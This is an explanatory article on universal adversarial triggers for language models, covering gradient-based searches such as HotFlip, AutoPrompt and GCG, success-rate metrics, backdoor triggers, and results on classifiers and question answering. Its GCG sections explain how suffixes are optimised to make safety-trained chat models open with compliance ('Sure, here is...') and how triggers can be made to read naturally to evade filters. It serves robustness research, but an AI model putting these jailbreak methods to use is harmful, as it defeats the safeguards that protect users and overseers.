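# Testing language models with universal adversarial triggers

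## What is a universal adversarial trigger, and why test a model with one?

A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed string of text that pushes a language model towards an output an attacker has chosen when it is added to almost any input of a given kind. Researchers search for these strings to measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps to its correct or intended behaviour when someone tampers with its input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) defined the term, and one of the triggers it reports is the single word "nobody".

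The model in that case does natural language inference. It takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair an entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis true), a contradiction, or neutral. For example, the premise "A woman is playing a violin in the street" entails the hypothesis "A woman is playing an instrument". Wallace and colleagues put "nobody" in front of every hypothesis and changed nothing else. Before the change, a classifier called the Decomposable Attention model labeled 89.46% of the entailment pairs correctly and 1.96% as contradictions. With "nobody" added, it labeled 99.43% of the same pairs as contradictions.

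"Nobody" is a negation, so one could argue that a hypothesis starting with it no longer follows from the premise. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports a similar search on fact-checking models, in which 8 of the 18 top triggers were negation words, including "nobody". Triggers that also had to preserve the claim's true label were less effective. Some of the effect may therefore come from a real change of meaning. But "Nobody a woman is playing an instrument" hardly denies anything, and a change of meaning seems unlikely to explain a jump from 2% to 99%.

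### Tokens, gradients and access

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens placed before or after the input. A trigger placed after the input is usually called a suffix.

The model represents each token as a list of numbers. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from a target output, which for an attacker is a wrong label or an unwanted answer. The gradient is the slope of that loss with respect to each number, so it shows which small changes would bring the output closer to the target. An attacker who has the gradient can shortlist promising replacement tokens instead of trying the whole vocabulary.

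Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "white-box" more broadly to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and "gray-box" for anything between that and black-box access. They concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but testers still make it, mainly to see how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary.

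Researchers search for a trigger on a source model and test it on a target model, which can be the same model. Wallace and colleagues found "nobody" by using the averaged gradients of two source models, Decomposable Attention and ESIM. They then tested the word on a third model that they had not used in the search, and its accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 90.88% to 0.50%. Success on a model outside the search is called transfer. The test also used a different portion of the dataset from the search.

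### Universal across inputs, or across models?

People often use "universal" without distinguishing between the claim that a single trigger works on many inputs and the claim that a single trigger works on many models. Either claim can be true without the other.

Wallace and colleagues build only the claim about inputs into their definition. In an ordinary targeted attack, the attacker has one input $t$ and wants trigger tokens $t_{adv}$ that make the model $f$ return a chosen label $\tilde{y}$. In the universal version, the attacker looks for the trigger with the lowest average loss over all inputs from a data distribution $\mathcal{T}$:

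$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\big]$$

The formula includes only one model. It averages over inputs, so the best available trigger can still fail on many of them. Universality is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed threshold for calling a trigger universal.

The idea came from image recognition, where the two claims had separate measurements from the start. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern of pixel changes that would make a classifier change its label for most natural images. They required two things of a pattern $v$: its size had to stay below a limit $\xi$, and the classifier $k$ had to give a different label for at least a share $1-\delta$ of images $x$ drawn from the distribution $\mu$ of natural images:

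$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Their procedure goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern doesn't change the network's label for an image, the procedure adds the smallest further change that would, then brings the total back within the size limit. They ran it on 10,000 images for each of six networks and tested the resulting patterns on 50,000 others. With a cap on how far any pixel value could move, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network. A pattern built from only 500 images changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new images, even though at least half of the dataset's 1,000 classes had no example among those 500.

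The patterns worked less well on networks other than the one they were computed on. The GoogLeNet pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of the new images but fooled another network, VGG-16, on only 39.2%. A pattern computed on VGG-19 transferred better and fooled every other network on at least 53.6%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called such patterns "doubly universal" but added that this held "to some extent".

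The method had to change for text because a word can only be replaced with another word, whereas a pixel can be shifted by an amount too small to see. A text trigger is therefore visible text added to the input, which is otherwise unchanged. The goal is usually narrower too. Any change of label counted as success for the image patterns, but Wallace and colleagues wanted a particular wrong output.

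Work on chat models has blurred the claim that a trigger works across inputs with the claim that it works across models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) studied triggers that make a safety-trained model comply with requests it should refuse. Its title uses "universal" to mean working across models. The paper tested a common belief that a trigger found on one chat model would work on others, and found inconsistent transfer across 13 open models. It also tested triggers on new unsafe instructions. Most of those found on models whose safety training consisted only of fine-tuning on example responses worked on the new instructions too, which is nearly the opposite of what a reader would expect if they took the title to be about inputs. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two claims by calling an attack "universal" when it works on a range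 of separate queries and "transferable" when it works beyond the model it came from.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested inputs on which the attack succeeds. For a chat model, Meade and colleagues define it as the proportion of unsafe instructions to which the model responds harmfully. The ASR depends heavily on the person or program that judges which responses are harmful.

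An ASR alone can mislead because models sometimes misbehave without a trigger. Meade and colleagues therefore report ΔASR, the ASR with the trigger minus the ASR without it. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 unsafe instructions. With the trigger attached, the model responds harmfully to 40 of them, so the ASR is 40%. Without the trigger, it responds harmfully to 15. The ΔASR is 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points, which is how much the trigger added. For "nobody", the correction is small because the model mislabelled only 1.96% of entailment pairs as contradictions without the trigger, which leaves a difference of 97.47 points.

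ΔASR is a net figure, so 25 points might mean that the trigger made the model misbehave on 25 new instructions, or that it did so on 30 and stopped the model from misbehaving on 5 others. Meade and colleagues also set negative values to zero. This is harmless for a single trigger, where a negative value just means that the attack failed. But if a tester does it before averaging over several triggers, a set with no overall effect can appear to have a small one. For example, differences of +6, −3 and −3 points average zero, but the average becomes +2 when the negative values are set to zero.

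The image researchers needed no such subtraction because their fooling rate compares each image's label with and without the pattern, so it is zero if the pattern changes no labels. But it counts any change of label, including a change from a wrong label to the right one.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks share vocabulary with universal triggers, and a test result means something different for each.

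An ordinary adversarial example is an altered version of one input. To attack another input, the attacker has to solve a new optimisation problem, normally with full knowledge of the model. With a universal trigger, the attacker does the computationally intensive search once, then attacks each new input by adding the same string. Single-input attacks are easier because each altered text only has to work on one input, so a high success rate for them does not imply that any one string would work on every input.

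Backdoors cause more confusion, because the phrase that activates one is also called a "trigger". *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting tampered models, defines a backdoor attack as one that implants a behaviour activated by a particular word or phrase. In one of its test cases, the phrase is the single token "pls", placed at both ends of the prompt. The attacker implants the behaviour during training, typically by adding altered examples to the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds that the attacker wants the model to behave normally when the phrase is absent, which is why ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor. A universal adversarial trigger requires no tampering with the model. Wallace and colleagues had no control over how their models were trained, and the trigger "nobody" worked because of what those models had learned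 from ordinary data.

A universal adversarial trigger and a backdoor trigger can look the same from the outside, because both are short strings that reliably change the output. Vassilev and colleagues describe a family of backdoor defences that use optimisation to reconstruct the likely trigger. A tester who finds a very effective string in a model of unknown origin cannot tell from the success rate alone whether somebody planted it.

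Hand-written jailbreaks differ from universal adversarial triggers mainly in how people find them. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt intended to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, so a trigger that does this to a chat model is a jailbreak too. But people write prompts that work through their meaning, for instance by asking the model to play a role. A gradient search doesn't require prompts to be meaningful and often returns gibberish, which human testers would be unlikely to find, as Meade and colleagues point out. Triggers can also be less garbled. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a filter on parts of speech and a penalty for improbable text to the search, and obtained triggers that were closer to natural phrases and still caused a sentiment classifier to fail. A hand-written prompt may also work on many requests,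 and red teams (people who attack a system to test it) speak of a "universal jailbreak" even when the wording varies from one request to the next.

### Why test with one fixed string?

Wallace and colleagues had practical reasons for wanting one string that works on all inputs, the most obvious being that people can share it. Finding a trigger requires a model to search on, but anyone who has the string can then use it without gradients, computing power or an understanding of the method. Exploiting the weakness no longer takes a specialist working on one input at a time, so it is more important to find it before somebody else does. If the trigger doesn't transfer to other models, though, it threatens only the users of the model it was found on.

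A fixed string also lets a tester measure weakness over a whole dataset. A successful attack on one input shows only that the model can fail on that input, which may be unusual. If the tester puts the same string in front of thousands of inputs that weren't used in the search, the success rate estimates how often the string works on inputs of that kind. A high rate is direct evidence of a weakness. A low rate could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was weak. Wallace and colleagues had limited computing power and suspected that larger search settings would have improved their attacks.

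The remaining reason has less to do with security. Because the trigger stays the same while everything around it varies, its effect cannot hang on the details of any one input, and so it must reflect some general pattern that the model has learned. To look for that pattern in the inference models, Wallace and colleagues turned to the training data and ranked every word in the hypotheses by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

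$$\text{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}$$

The score is high when a word appears with a label far more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. The models had evidently learned to associate the word with that label, and they applied the association largely regardless of the premise. Some triggers are harder to interpret. The ones that Wallace and colleagues found for GPT-2, a text-generating model, were nonsensical, and word counts of this kind don't obviously explain why they worked.

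## How is a universal trigger found?

Finding a trigger means solving the optimisation problem in the definition by Wallace and colleagues, which is to minimise the expected loss of the target output over all inputs of a given kind. Nobody can average over every possible film review, so in practice they take a batch $B$, which is a small sample of inputs, and minimise the average loss on that:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(t_{adv}) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)\big)$$

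Trying every trigger would take too much computation. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word triggers, and the model would have to process each one with every input in the batch.

The standard way to minimise a loss is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a quantity slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for pixels but not directly for text. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of the tokens in the vocabulary are isolated points among all possible embeddings, so a small step away from one usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token.

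Suppose that a sentiment classifier uses embeddings of two numbers and that an attacker wants it to label positive reviews as negative. The trigger is a single word, currently "the", with the embedding (0, 0). Averaged over a batch of positive reviews, the gradient of the loss is (−1, 0.5), so the loss falls as the first number rises and the second falls. The only other words available are "lamp" at (1, 0), "river" at (0, −1), "spoon" at (1, −1) and "cloud" at (−1, 1). A gradient step of size 0.4 leads to (0.4, −0.2). No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "the", so rounding to the nearest word undoes the step. A step twice as large leads to (0.8, −0.4), which rounds to "lamp".

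Some searches work by stepping and rounding. Wallace and colleagues tried one and found that it converged more slowly than the method they adopted. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran both kinds of search on a sentiment classifier that labelled 91% of positive reviews correctly. The trigger found by stepping and rounding reduced that figure to 68%, and the trigger found by the other method reduced it to 9%.

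### Scoring every replacement at once

The better method estimates the effect of each possible replacement without running the model on it. It comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which altered single texts to fool classifiers that read one character at a time. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" made a classifier relabel a news story from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Finding that change by brute force would mean running the classifier once for every possible letter in every position. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead ran it forward once to get the loss and backward once to get the gradient, which they used to estimate the effect of each change.

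HotFlip looks for changes that raise the loss of the correct label on one text. Wallace and colleagues look for changes that lower the loss of a chosen label, and they average the gradient over a batch, so a replacement scores well only if it looks promising across the inputs as a whole. If the token at position $i$ has the embedding $e_i$, the estimated change in loss from replacing it with a token whose embedding is $e'$ is

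$$\Delta_i(e') = (e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

The most negative score is the best. The score is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line from one token to the other. Scoring a token means multiplying two short lists of numbers once, and for the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, scoring the entire vocabulary took less computation than running the model once.

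In the toy example, the embedding of "the" is (0, 0), so each candidate's score is the dot product of its embedding and the gradient. For "spoon", this is 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 0.5 = −1.5. Suppose the attacker then runs the classifier with the two best-scoring words and measures the exact loss.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.7 |
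| river | (0, −1) | −0.5 | not measured |
| spoon | (1, −1) | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| cloud | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | not measured |

An attacker who relied on the estimate would choose "spoon". An attacker who checked would choose "lamp", which has the lower exact loss.

The estimate can be wrong because the gradient gives the slope at "the", while the replacement token lies some distance away. The straight-line formula also favours distant tokens, since going twice as far in a good direction doubles the predicted gain. "Spoon" is about 1.4 units from "the", while "lamp" is only 1 unit away. High-scoring tokens are therefore often distant, where the estimate is least reliable. The usual remedy is to use the gradient only to make a shortlist, then run the model on those tokens.

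### The search step by step

Wallace and colleagues first choose the trigger's length. Longer triggers are more effective but easier to notice. One sentiment classifier labelled 86.2% of positive reviews correctly without a trigger, 46% with a one-word trigger, 29.1% with a three-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

They then fill the trigger with a neutral word by repeating "the", add it to every input in a batch, and compute the averaged gradient at each position. They work through the positions from left to right. At the first, they put each of the best-scoring replacements (20, for example) into the trigger and measure its exact loss on the batch. They keep the best few versions of the trigger, perhaps five, and try the next position's shortlist in each of them. Five versions with 20 candidates each make 100 triggers to check, which they cut back to five before moving on. They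 repeat the whole procedure on new batches until the trigger stops changing.

Keeping several versions in this way is called beam search. It helps because tokens interact. A word that ranks third at its position may turn out to be the best choice once the next word is in place, and a search that kept only the top-ranked word would already have discarded it.

On a sentiment classifier, Wallace and colleagues found that checking more candidates per position greatly improved the results, even when they kept only one version of the trigger. Adding beam search, which keeps several versions, helped little or not at all against classifiers but helped substantially against models that answer questions about a passage. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from beam search on their news classifier, where keeping only the best version worked worse, especially for producing high-confidence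 errors. The two findings don't conflict, because Ebrahimi and colleagues were altering individual texts.

The search's starting point made little difference. Wallace and colleagues got similar results when they began with the token closest to the average of all embeddings, and when they restarted the search from several random triggers, the final losses were close together. They concluded that many effective triggers exist. If so, blocking the one string that a search returned does not remove the weakness.

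### AutoPrompt and GCG

The same kind of search can also improve a model's performance. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used it to find out what models had already learned from ordinary text. They rewrote tasks such as sentiment analysis as fill-in-the-blank questions, added the same trigger tokens to every input, and searched for tokens that made the correct answer more probable. An attacker would need to change little in this method except the target output. With the best trigger, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film-review sentences correctly without any training on the task, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

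AutoPrompt changes one position per step. It scores the vocabulary for that position, runs the model on each of the highest-scoring tokens and keeps the best. Shin and colleagues evaluate these candidates on a different batch from the one used to compute the gradient, which guards against choosing a token that works only on the first batch. They also test the trigger on held-out data after every iteration and return the best one found, which may not be the last. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes a version that picks the position at random and rejects any candidate that doesn't improve the current loss.

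Safety-trained chat models were harder to attack, and researchers who had tried automatic searches on them reported that they couldn't produce reliable attacks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, succeeded with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt. GCG shortlists replacement tokens for every position in the suffix, rather than choosing one position in advance. It then takes a random sample from all the shortlists together, runs the model on each sampled candidate and adopts the one with the lowest exact loss.

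GCG has to sample because there are too many possible changes to check at each step. Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 640,000 ways to change one token. GCG uses the gradient to narrow these to 256 per position, or 5,120 in total, and checks a random 512 of them, about a tenth. Each step picks the best candidate in this sample, so runs with different random seeds can end with different suffixes. The published algorithm adopts that candidate even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

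With the same number of exact checks per step, GCG got the open chat model Vicuna to output an exact target string in 88% of cases, and AutoPrompt did so in 25%. The difference is that GCG considers every position in the suffix at each step, while AutoPrompt considers only one. Zou and colleagues describe the size of the effect as surprising. A plausible explanation is that some positions already hold a good token, and AutoPrompt wastes its checks when it picks one of them. GCG spreads its checks across the suffix, so a few are likely to fall on positions where a different token would work better.

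### Many requests and several models

A suffix that works on one request isn't universal. To find one that works on many, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over a set of training requests, and they can add up losses over several source models as well. If $x^{(j)}$ is a request, $y^{(j)}$ is the opening that the attacker wants the model to give and $p_m$ is the probability according to model $m$, the search looks for the suffix $s$ that solves

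$$\min_{s} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{c} -\log p_m\big(y^{(j)} \mid x^{(j)}, s\big)$$

GCG uses the same sum to choose among the sampled candidates. To make the shortlists, it adds up gradients after limiting the size of each one so that no single request dominates. Adding gradients from different models is straightforward only if the models divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise the matching entries refer to different replacements.

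The number of requests, $c$, grows during the search. GCG starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than using every request from the start. They don't explain why, but early in the search the suffix fails on every request, and different requests are probably helped by different changes to it. A suffix that already works on three requests is a better starting point for a fourth.

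Some searches for a universal trigger don't need a varied set of inputs. Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that would make GPT-2 produce offensive text, and they got similar results when they left the user's input out of the search and used only thirty hand-written examples of the target output. Their target was a type of content unrelated to the user's input. An attack on a chat model has to make it respond to the particular request, so the search has to take the requests into account.

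### Why aim for an affirmative opening?

GCG needs a target to minimise the loss against. Zou and colleagues rejected using a complete harmful answer as the target for two reasons. A request usually has many possible answers, and the model may never be likely to give the one the attacker wrote. A complete answer also fits only one request, so it is of little use in finding a suffix that works on many.

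They aimed instead for an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. For a harmless request such as "Suggest a name for my cat", the target would be "Sure, here is a name for your cat". The attacker doesn't specify the rest of the response. The idea is that a chat model generates each token based on all the text before it, so once it has agreed to a request, it will most likely go on to fulfill it. The target restates the request because a suffix could also make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject and asking for a joke, and the model would then tell a joke.

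The opening is only a proxy for a harmful answer. A model can begin by agreeing and then decline, or produce something vague and harmless. It can also comply fully in words the attacker didn't anticipate, so the loss stays high even though the attack has worked.

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) ran GCG for 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, and attached the suffix with the lowest training loss to new harmful requests. The responses lacked stock refusal phrases 76% of the time, compared with 39% without a suffix, but neither of two classifiers that look for harmful content counted any of the attacks as successful. This shows that a search can make progress on its own objective without producing any harmful answers. It doesn't show how often the proxy fails in general, because the result comes from one suffix found in a short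 search, and a response without a refusal phrase doesn't necessarily have the target opening.

The proxy also distorts a search over many requests. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breadth Beats Depth* that the loss for a request doesn't drop to zero once the attack works on it, because the model never gives the exact target opening a probability of 1. Requests that the suffix already handles still contribute to the average loss, so the search keeps optimizing for them and gives too little weight to harder requests.

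### Triggers that read like ordinary text

An unconstrained search usually produces incoherent text, which a reader or a simple filter can spot. Researchers have tried to make triggers more natural by changing the search space or adding restrictions to the search.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, changed the space. They took a text generator that turns a list of random numbers, called a noise vector, into a short phrase, and they searched over noise vectors instead of tokens. A noise vector can change by any small amount, so gradient steps are possible again, and whatever vector the search arrives at, the generator turns it into words. At each step, they move the vector $n$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$:

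$$n_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big[\, n_k + \eta \, \nabla_{n_k} \mathcal{L}(F(x'), y) \,\big]$$

Here $x'$ is an input with the generated phrase in front of it, $F$ is the classifier and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the vector within $\epsilon$ of its starting point. Without that limit, the search could reach vectors unlike any the generator had learned to handle, and the phrases would stop making sense. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting vectors and ranked the resulting phrases by a weighted sum of the classifier's accuracy and the phrase's improbability according to GPT-2.

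The more natural triggers were somewhat less effective. With eight-word triggers, the newer method cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%, while the method of Wallace and colleagues cut it to 2.85%. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 26.95% with the newer method and 15.51% with the older one. When human raters compared one trigger from each method, 78% chose the newer method's trigger as more natural. But when raters judged a single text on its own, only 44% called the newer method's text natural, compared with 23% for the older method's text and 83% for real text.

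Arockiaraj and colleagues restricted the token search. Their part-of-speech filter kept only those of the 100 candidates per position that fitted a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and they used GPT-2 to penalize improbable text. Their natural triggers cut accuracy to as little as 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones, compared with 9% on both for the unrestricted search.

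The 4% figure is odd because a grammatical filter can't improve the best trigger available. The unrestricted search could also have chosen any trigger that passes the filter, so it must have missed a better one. The standard search can therefore stop well short of the worst case, even on a small classifier with three-word triggers.

A more basic problem with these triggers is that they contain words like "disgusting" and "garbage". Putting "disgusting garbage" in front of a favourable review changes what the text says, so a classifier that then calls it negative has arguably not made a mistake. Wallace and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words from their search for this reason, and Song and colleagues did the same. When such words are allowed, a gradient search does little better than random sampling. Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled random words and kept the combination with the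 best loss, which cut accuracy on positive reviews to 11%, almost as low as their gradient search did. They also measured accuracy on the development data, which Wallace and colleagues use for searching and not for testing. Their results show that a filter can produce grammatical triggers, but give little evidence of how well triggers work when the words have to be neutral.

### Soft tokens

Another way round the problem of discrete tokens is to pretend during the search that a position can hold a mixture of them. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, give every token $v$ in the vocabulary an adjustable score $W_{k,v}$ at each position $k$ and turn the scores into proportions that add up to 1:

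$$P_{k,v} = \frac{\exp\big((W_{k,v} + g_{k,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u} \exp\big((W_{k,u} + g_{k,u})/\tau\big)}$$

The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these proportions. Since the scores can change by any amount, ordinary gradient descent can optimize them. The random term $g$ makes the search try different mixtures, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the mixture is. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token. At the end, the search keeps only the highest-scoring token at each position.

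The last step is the weak point. In the toy example, a half-and-half mixture of "lamp" and "spoon" sits at (1, −0.5). The loss there might be very low, but no word has that embedding, so the attacker has to use "lamp" at 0.7 or "spoon" at 0.9. Cakar and colleagues call this drop in performance the "projection gap". Lowering the temperature during the search narrows the gap because the mixtures become more like single tokens before the search ends. Soor and colleagues lower the temperature only from 1.0 to 0.9, so most of the sharpening has to come from the scores themselves.

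Their objective also differs in that they raise the loss of the correct answer, across five tasks at once, instead of aiming for a particular wrong one. They also subtract the loss that the correct label would have without any input, to correct for models that favour "yes", for instance, whatever the question. The suffix doesn't occur in the subtracted term, so for a label with only one spelling the term has no effect on the gradient during the search. It matters only when a label has several spellings, such as "yes" and "Yes.", because it changes how much weight the search gives to each.

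Soor and colleagues tested four-token suffixes on Qwen2-1.5B, the model used for the search. Depending on the task, the suffixes lowered accuracy by 6 to 28 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples, and by 8 to 37 points when it contained four. Soor and colleagues also ran the older methods, and most of the effects were much smaller. Without worked examples, neither the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues nor AutoPrompt shifted accuracy by more than 3 points on any task. With four examples, AutoPrompt did no better, but the older trigger search cut accuracy at recognising paraphrases by 41 points, more than the new method did on any task. However, Soor and colleagues describe that older search as taking a gradient step and moving to the nearest token. Wallace and colleagues tried this stepping-and-rounding search and set it aside, and it did badly in the comparison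 by Arockiaraj and colleagues. If the description matches what Soor and colleagues ran, their comparison probably understates how well the original method would have done.

### Results depend on the search

In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared GCG with two soft-token searches, which work on continuous values. One used the same Gumbel-softmax technique, and neither produced an exact target string from either of the chat models they tested. By 2026, Cakar and colleagues had a soft-token search that did at least as well as GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and took about 2.5 minutes instead of 81. That comparison, however, measured success only by the absence of refusal phrases, the measure that gave 76% where the harm classifiers gave 0%. The gain in speed is therefore better supported than the claim that the attacks are equally good.

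Xiao and colleagues changed only the search, kept the model fixed, and used a harm classifier as the judge. Their method spreads the computation over several short runs instead of one long one. With the same total of 500 update steps, it raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%. The same change raised the rates of two published GCG variants from 29.8% to 66.8% and from 64.3% to 82.7%. The same model would have seemed to resist between 17% and 70% of attacks, depending on which of these six searches a tester used.

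A robustness figure therefore goes out of date when better attacks are found. Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights have not changed since its release in 2023, but an attack success rate measured with that year's search methods now seems to underestimate how vulnerable the model has always been.

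## What have triggers shown about classifiers, question answering and reasoning?

The 2019 experiments by Wallace and colleagues still matter because they used triggers to find out what models had learned, as well as to make them fail. The models they attacked are obsolete, and the error rates don't show how current systems would perform. The experiments covered sentiment analysis, natural language inference, question answering and text generation. For every task except text generation, the researchers searched for triggers on one portion of the data and tested them on another.

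### Sentiment and inference

The main sentiment classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The search for triggers excluded sentiment words, so the three-word trigger that cut its accuracy on positive reviews to 29.1% included "zoning" and "tapping", which have nothing to do with film quality. Another three-word trigger cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

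The second trigger contained "comedy" twice. That word expresses no opinion either, but Arockiaraj and colleagues later counted the words in the training reviews and found that, excluding very common words, "comedy" was among the three most frequent in positive reviews. The classifier had probably learned to treat the word as a sign of a positive review.

Wallace and colleagues attacked another sentiment classifier one character at a time. A made-up four-character "word" cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. The strings included punctuation marks and meant nothing, so they probably didn't change what the reviews said.

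In the inference task, the attack adds a single word to the front of the hypothesis. The five best words for each correct label were tested on three models, one of which was not used in the search for those words. The table gives each model's accuracy without a trigger and its average accuracy with the five words.

| Correct label | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Decomposable Attention with ELMo (not in the search) |
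|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.1% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The collapse on entailment is the most dramatic result and the easiest to dispute. A premise entails a hypothesis only if it supports all of it. A word added to the hypothesis can bring in something the premise doesn't support, so the correct label may no longer be entailment. Finding such a word also takes very little searching. Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled words at random and kept the one with the best loss, "sisters", which cut entailment accuracy from 91% to 0.6%. Their gradient search got it down to 0.1%.

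Contradictions are a cleaner test. If the premise is that a woman is playing a violin and the hypothesis is that she is asleep, adding an unrelated phrase doesn't make them compatible. Single-word triggers caused few errors on contradictions, with average drops of only 8 to 19 points.

Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this tendency, because the words that would increase the overlap differ for every premise. This would explain why triggers rarely made the models label contradictions as entailments, but a trigger could also have made them label contradictions as neutral. Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to produce both errors. Their best word for producing entailment labels reduced accuracy on contradictions from 80% to 66%, and their best word for producing neutral labels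 reduced it to 60%.

Longer triggers lowered accuracy far more than single words did. Song and colleagues attacked an ESIM model with eight-word triggers, and its accuracy on contradictions fell from 79.8% to 26.8% with their natural-sounding trigger and to 23.0% with one from the older search. One-word triggers had lowered the accuracy of a model of the same design by only 8 points, so the apparent robustness on contradictions was mostly due to the triggers being so short.

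Song and colleagues also reduced accuracy on entailment to zero with a phrase about some women taking a photograph the month before. Hardly any premise would support that phrase, so a careful human reader who took it as part of the hypothesis would also stop choosing "entailment" and score close to zero against the original labels.

### What the inference triggers revealed about the data

The dispute over labels matters less if the aim is to find out what the models rely on. Earlier research had shown that some words in the hypotheses of the SNLI dataset are associated with particular labels, regardless of the premise. The search mostly returned words of this kind as triggers, such as "nobody".

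Wallace and colleagues then chose triggers without the gradient search. They took the words with the strongest statistical association with contradiction and put them in front of hypotheses that the premise entailed. The accuracy of the Decomposable Attention model fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". "No" is a negation and might change the meaning of a hypothesis, but nothing about "tv" implies contradiction. Most likely, "tv" appeared often in the contradictory hypotheses of the training data and the model learned the association.

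An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal this, because the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples and contain the same associations. A model that relies on them still scores well. A trigger adds the word to examples where the answer associated with it is wrong, which can mislead such a model. This is the main argument for using triggers to analyze models as well as attack them.

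### Question answering and text generation

In SQuAD, the dataset used for question answering, the answer to each question is a span of consecutive words in an accompanying paragraph. Wallace and colleagues added a trigger to the paragraph and tried to make the model choose an answer from inside the trigger. For "where" questions, for example, they fixed "new york" as the target answer and searched for the words to put around it.

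An attack counted as successful only if the predicted span matched the target exactly. If the target was "new york", the answer "new york where" counted as a failure, as did a wrong answer from elsewhere in the paragraph. The success rates therefore leave out some of the errors that the triggers caused. On a model called BiDAF, the triggers succeeded on 48.3% of 1,109 "who" questions, 46.7% of 478 "where" questions, 44.0% of 713 "when" questions and 31.6% of 155 "why" questions. Adding the target answer without the rest of the trigger worked much less often.

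Several follow-up tests helped to explain these results:

- **Cutting the question down.** The researchers reduced every question to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. With nothing else to go on, BiDAF chose the span in the trigger because it was the right type of answer. In the original test, the rest of the question had protected the model only a little more than half the time.
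- **Swapping the answer.** Replacing "new york" with "los angeles", and leaving the other words alone, changed the success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%. Replacing the target for "who" questions with another name lowered it from 48.3% to 40.8%. Most of the effect must come from the words around the answer, since it survives a change of answer.
- **Shuffling the words.** Random reorderings of the surrounding words usually did badly, but the best ones came close to the original trigger. Word order matters, and more than one order works.

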